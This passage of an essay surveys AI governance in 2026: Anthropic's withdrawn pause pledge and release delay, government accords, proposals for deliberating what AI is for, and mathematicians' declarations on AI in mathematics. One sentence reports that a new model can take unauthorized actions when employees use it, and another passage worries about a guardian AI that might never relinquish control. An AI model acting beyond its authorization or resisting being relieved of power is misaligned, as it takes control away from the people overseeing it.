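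The ambiguous tests are the weakest of these reasons. They explain why Anthropic could not persuade other companies that a line had been crossed, but a careful company can still stop when it is unsure. Anthropic says it did apply stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The third reason is stronger, because a company that promises to wait for a safeguard it can never build alone is promising to wait indefinitely.

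Competition seems to have been the deciding factor. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to stop.

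The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, replacing the old promise. The company also publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders therefore get more information but have fewer commitments they can enforce. By July, Anthropic had revised the new version four times.

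### A protest and a delay

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company itself warns about. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center's announcement charged Anthropic with presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

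The statement also says that the company "quietly" weakened its safety pledges. The February decision certainly weakened the pledge, but calling it quiet is unfair because Anthropic announced and explained it in public. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record.

In the text, the signers agreed that Anthropic should not gain more power in the name of safety, but they did not ask it or anyone else to stop, so their signatures should not be counted as support for a pause. They include Tegmark and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

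On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the public release of its newest model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes an essay in which Amodei wrote that the company's filters against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei said he might extend the delay in January if he was not satisfied.

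This shows that a company can hold back a product even when its competitors do not. Delaying a release is a smaller step than the pause the 2023 letter requested, because the model already exists. The delay costs the company sales but protects the public only from dangers that come with wide use. The model can still take unauthorized actions when employees use it, which is presumably why Anthropic restricted internal use too.

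Amodei also supported pauses required by law. He considered limiting companies' computing power for AI research, but preferred blocking the training and release of new models until developers had matching safeguards, because this would reward companies for making their models safer. He suggested that Congress let a federal center for AI standards decide when a pause was necessary. His proposal resembles the promise Anthropic had dropped in February, but it would bind every American developer. Musk had asked the governors for the same thing in 2017. It would address the objection about careless American companies but not the one about China.

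### What governments offer instead

On September 14, 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). Fifteen days later, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will apply them.

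The accord does not require anyone to stop training a model. Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Congress may want more regulation, since the Democrats who won the House in November have called it a top priority.

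The administration has also made the argument harder to follow. On the day of the accord, an executive order directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", though it did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Under that usage, a ban on superintelligence would cover all AI, including spam filters.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries on November 30 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), he warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

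Burnham's main demand addresses the fear of a takeover but not the 2023 letter's question about automating fulfilling jobs, because people can do that while remaining in full control. "Beneficial use" comes closer to addressing that question, if the countries that sign the compact discuss which uses are beneficial and for whom. Burnham has not proposed halting any work in the meantime. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.

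## Who could decide what AI is for, and how?

Audits and safety teams don't settle who should decide what AI is for. In 2018, Kissinger proposed a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. Some philosophers would prefer that humanity as a whole spend centuries deciding. In September 2026, 25 mathematicians spent about a week trying to decide what AI is for in mathematics.

### Kissinger's commission and the one that met

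Kissinger became interested in AI after hearing a conference talk about Go that he had almost skipped. He arranged informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities, which made him more worried. He wanted a commission because he thought nobody else had both the knowledge and the incentive to ask how AI would change people. In his view, scientists and companies wanted to push their discoveries further rather than understand them. Philosophers knew too little about the machines or were too awed by them, and governments were more interested in security and intelligence gathering.

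He also thought that philosophy and technology were arriving in the wrong order. In his account, the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights that a new technology, the printing press, spread across Europe, whereas AI had arrived before any philosophy to guide it. But by his own dates the press came in the fifteenth century, long before the Enlightenment, so printing had no guiding philosophy at first either. AI is therefore less unusual than he suggested, though the precedent is not reassuring, because printed pamphlets also helped to fuel Europe's religious wars.

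Congress did create a commission that August, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its final report in 2021 warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. Congress had asked how to advance AI for national security, so the commissioners had little reason to ask what else AI should be for. Kissinger had predicted that governments would look at AI this way.

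Also in 2021, Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher published a book, *The Age of AI*. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the lawyer Marc Rotenberg complained that the book left out the warning in Kissinger's essay. He objected most to its assumption that AI's advance is inevitable, and quoted a passage saying that failing to use an AI that outperforms people at a task may come to seem "perverse or even negligent". Whether that is true depends on what the task is for. For example, a school that let a program write its pupils' essays would defeat the purpose of setting them, even if the program wrote better essays than any pupil.

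In The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, a journalist who watched Kissinger and Schmidt discuss the book that December found Rotenberg's complaint mostly right, though some of Kissinger's gloom remained. At the event, Rotenberg asked how AI might strengthen democratic principles. Three and a half years after asking for a commission, Kissinger replied that someone should study this, but "I don't yet know how to approach it". His honest answer suggests a weakness in his proposal. Eminent thinkers may know a great deal without knowing what everyone else wants, and the president who picks them could easily pick people who already agree.

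Other governments had done more by then. Rotenberg notes that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019, and that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, endorsed a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. Many national plans call for "trustworthy" and "human-centric" AI. These conditions apply to every use of AI, but they don't help anyone choose between uses. For example, an AI tutor that replaces teachers and one that helps them could both be trustworthy.

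### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would take its time to work out what it really wants before doing anything momentous and irreversible, such as settling the galaxy. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that humanity should first reach "existential security", which means reducing the risk of extinction, or of any other permanent ruin of its prospects, to a very low level. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay that defends the long reflection, quotes him as saying that humanity would at last have "room to breathe".

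Estimates of how long a long reflection should last vary widely, and nobody has a method for calculating the right length. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several of them. Ord suggests centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggest perhaps tens of thousands of years in a research agenda, and MacAskill has said perhaps a million.

Ordinary life would continue under the proposal, which makes it less strange than it sounds from these numbers. People would still cure diseases, build houses and argue about politics. They would avoid only actions that might be huge, irreversible mistakes. Ord hopes they would eventually settle which future is best, but he thinks they could take each irreversible step before then if they were confident enough about the general direction.

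Ord wants humanity to make itself safe before it decides on its purposes, but AI makes that order hard to keep. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people can eliminate the risks to humanity without first making the kind of momentous decisions they were supposed to postpone. If the only reliable protection against dangerous AI were a powerful system that stopped anyone from building it, somebody would have to tell that system what to protect and what to forbid. They would be choosing a purpose in a hurry, before the long reflection had begun.

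A defender of Ord can reply that the system needs only a temporary purpose, which is to keep people's options open. Caretaker governments similarly run a country until an election without changing its constitution. But a caretaker government knows when the election is and expects to lose power if it ignores the result. A system that guards humanity for thousands of years would need an equally strong reason to step aside, and engineers do not yet know how to guarantee that it would have one.

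### Can anyone speak for everyone?

No parliament represents all of humanity, and the United Nations represents governments, some of which nobody elected. The signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that unelected technology leaders must not decide the future of civilization, but the signatories were also unelected. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek, writing about the letter in Project Syndicate, argued that earlier inventions gave people mastery over nature, whereas AI means giving up control altogether. If he is right, whether people can still decide what AI is for matters more than who should decide.

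Someone is already deciding what AI is for, so the lack of a perfect body to do it is a weaker objection than it seems. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) describes a dominant vision of AI in which autonomous machines outperform people in more and more fields. It argues that this vision tends to concentrate decisions in "an engineering elite", and that AI could instead help people create and cooperate. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that researchers should not organize their field around artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do whatever people can. Companies chose that goal without asking the public. A citizens' panel would be imperfect too, but it should be compared with those companies.

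A harder objection is that people's values may differ forever. Ord's final answer may not exist, or may exist without ever convincing everyone. Societies have lived with such disagreement before. European countries that adopted religious toleration agreed, slowly and after much killing, on what believers could not do to one another, without ever settling which church was right. People could similarly agree that nobody may use AI to impose one vision of the future on everyone else, and leave other questions about the future open.

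Toleration works best when each person can go their own way, but some choices about AI do not allow that. A parent can refuse to let a chatbot teach their child, but the child will still live in a world that chatbots have shaped.

It may also be impossible to say what a technology is for before people have used it, as Dertouzos told Joy. That is a good reason to keep revising any answer, but it doesn't justify waiting until the technology is in use to give one, because by then people depend on whatever the first sellers happened to offer.

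### What does waiting cost?

In a 1972 letter from Stanford University, McCarthy raised a downside of waiting. He told Michie that humanity had too many urgent technological problems to give up any method that might help.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most extreme version of this calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposed that our descendants could settle the local supercluster of galaxies and use the energy of its stars to run human minds on computers. On his assumptions, each century of delay would lose about 10<sup>38</sup> potential human lives.

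Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay. The stars will last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. If the useful future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of it, and would be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by a little over one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, MacAskill's million years would be worth it for a reduction of about a tenth of a point.

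This reasoning counts people who might exist in the future as much as people who exist now. Bostrom pointed out that someone who cares only about people already alive has more reason to hurry, since those people, such as a 60-year-old with a fatal illness, may die before the benefits arrive. So people cannot decide how long to deliberate without first deciding whose lives count, which is one of the questions they meant to deliberate about.

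The long reflection would do the sick very little harm, because it would come after the dangerous period and would not hold back medicine. Pausing AI before then might hold back medicine, which was Max More's objection to relinquishment.

### What is mathematics for?

Mathematicians have already had to discuss what they want from AI, and they had some advantages over humanity as a whole. They are few, have an international union, and are used to settling arguments. In June 2026 a group of them published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the union endorses. Rodrigo Ochigame, who helped organize the workshop where the idea emerged, told Leiden University (2026) that people with different points of view had worked on the declaration for several months and agreed on the main points.

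According to a University of Edinburgh summary, the Leiden Declaration makes recommendations to mathematicians, mathematical organizations, and governments, and asks companies to meet the standards of academic research. More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed it when Columbia News published *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. At the profession's congress in Philadelphia in July 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed why the field needs to ask philosophical questions about its goals (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). A panel recorded there for Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026) discussed what mathematicians value about doing mathematics.

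On September 11, three days after OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". Tao (2026), introducing *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, wrote that it had grown out of a week of discussions. He regretted that there had been no time to consult as widely as the Leiden group had.

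The medalists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, because nobody could do it without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. When a machine produces solutions directly, it breaks the link between solving and understanding. The medalists fear that ever faster production of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also complain that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.

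This is the same problem as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory, but with theorems instead of bottles. When only people could solve the problems, mathematicians did not have to say whether they wanted answers or understanding, because they got both.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed that there was a crisis but would not sign the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps, to those who want understanding and use problems to get it. He thought the declaration could be taken to mean that the first group, which includes him, had the wrong temperament.

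Gowers nevertheless supported one of the medalists' points with a story from his childhood. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that the cubes of two positive whole numbers never add up to the cube of a third, and that the same is true of every higher power. He started by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between these are always 6, or 3 × 2 × 1. He found that fourth powers lead in the same way to 24, or 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. He never proved the theorem, but the attempt helped him understand such sequences much better when he later learned about them in class.

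The mathematician Leonhard Euler had proved the theorem for cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers didn't know that. So a problem can still teach people after someone else has solved it, and AI will not use up the supply of good exercises. But AI removes the chance to be first, and with it much of a university's reason to pay someone to spend ten years on one problem.

Other critics were harsher. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans pointed out that mathematicians had picked the Millennium Prize problems themselves and offered $1 million for each solution. In one of the replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters more than results but noted that universities hire and promote people by counting their papers.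 He thought it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at it. He is right that the medalists missed a chance to propose changes that mathematicians could make without any company's permission.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicted that the objections would "not age well". He argued that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully understood. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages and took decades. He also compared mathematics with finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge but which anyone can now do with a satellite receiver. The comparison assumes that mathematicians want answers in the same way that sailors wanted to know their position, which is the point in dispute.

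McCarthy anticipated this argument in the same 1972 letter. He considered the suggestion that people should not use AI for scientific discoveries, just as mountain climbers would not consider reaching the summit by helicopter. He replied that if science was to become a game, "better later than sooner". His reply is convincing for medicine, where patients do not care whether the discoverer enjoyed the work. It is less convincing for pure mathematics, where there is often no urgent need for the answer. The medalists' complaint also differs from the climbers'. They say that earlier climbers left a path others could follow, and that a helicopter leaves none.

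The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures by September 16. That is impressive support, but signing a finished text is quick and doesn't involve deciding what it should say. The declaration did not call for anyone to stop, and it acknowledged that the outcome would largely depend on the people who control the technology. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI each settled another famous problem.

Also on September 16, a group of 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about AI's risk to the survival of humanity. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, says that mathematicians can see without relying on the companies' publicity that the speed of AI's development is very worrying. Mathematicians wrote another letter within a week of this one, about their small profession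 losing its purpose.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Most people may have more time than the mathematicians had. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organizations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but doctors cannot prescribe a new drug until it has completed clinical trials, which take years.

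On this view, hospitals, courts and schools decide a little of what AI is for each time they adopt or refuse a system, so people do not need a world assembly to decide it. These institutions already have rules about who may take part in such decisions. Kapoor and his coauthors accept that slowing change can give people time to shape it. But they oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

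Institutions have little power to slow the use of AI in mathematics. A proof doesn't need anything like a clinical trial before it is published, and once a computer has checked it, no institution can hold it back. AI therefore reached the center of the subject in months. Institutions will probably set the pace of AI adoption in medicine and law, but have much less influence over it in writing, programming and other work that a person can do alone with a computer.

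Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether drug testing could be faster. Faster testing would benefit patients, but the delays that keep a cure from them also give people time to think about less welcome uses. A reformer would have to work out which delays are worth keeping.

### Life after being the cleverest

The Strategist's essay asks what people would do with themselves if engineers made AI safe and governments shared the wealth fairly. Its author thinks civilizations find their meaning in exploring and discovering, and imagines that we ask a machine one of our deepest questions and are "too stupid to understand" the answer it gives.

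Most people have never been the cleverest at anything, and they live meaningful lives. A keen amateur chess player loses nothing when a program becomes champion, because many people could already beat them. But if machines outthought everyone, people would lose their share in a common project. Someone who will never make a discovery can still be proud that people make them, or hope that their daughter will.

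The loss is greater for the people who make the discoveries. Gowers leads a group at Cambridge that tries to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models now prove theorems without the group's insights, and he writes that one of the main motivations for its work has gone. He still finds the question of how people prove theorems valuable. Many other people will probably also keep an interest but lose a reason that used to justify it to others.

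The Strategist essay expresses hope that people will spend more time as parents, partners and friends, roles it says only humans can fully fill for one another. But it adds that AI can already simulate empathy better than anyone expected a few years ago. People may end up with fewer friends if enough of them settle for the simulation, as some of ELIZA's users were ready to do with a much worse program. This could happen even though simulated empathy does not make a friend's company worth less.

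Pope Leo XIV wrote his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, about human dignity. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's defense of workers in the new industrial economy. Ten days later he spoke at its launch (Leo XIV (2026), in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*).

In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God made them, whatever they can or cannot do. If that is so, a cleverer machine cannot lower anyone's standing. People who do not share this belief often reach the same conclusion, since hardly anyone thinks that a brilliant person has more rights than a slow one. This reasoning addresses the fear of losing our standing better than the fear of having nothing worth doing, because a mathematician can be sure of her dignity and still not know how to spend her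 time.

In October, Leo told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, October 2026). Kissinger had doubted that people could agree even on what "ethical" means. Leo may be right about some principles, such as keeping decisions about life, freedom and the use of force under human oversight, because people of many faiths and none could accept them. An institution that enforced these principles would keep AI out of some decisions, but it would still have to ask a school what it wanted its pupils to learn.
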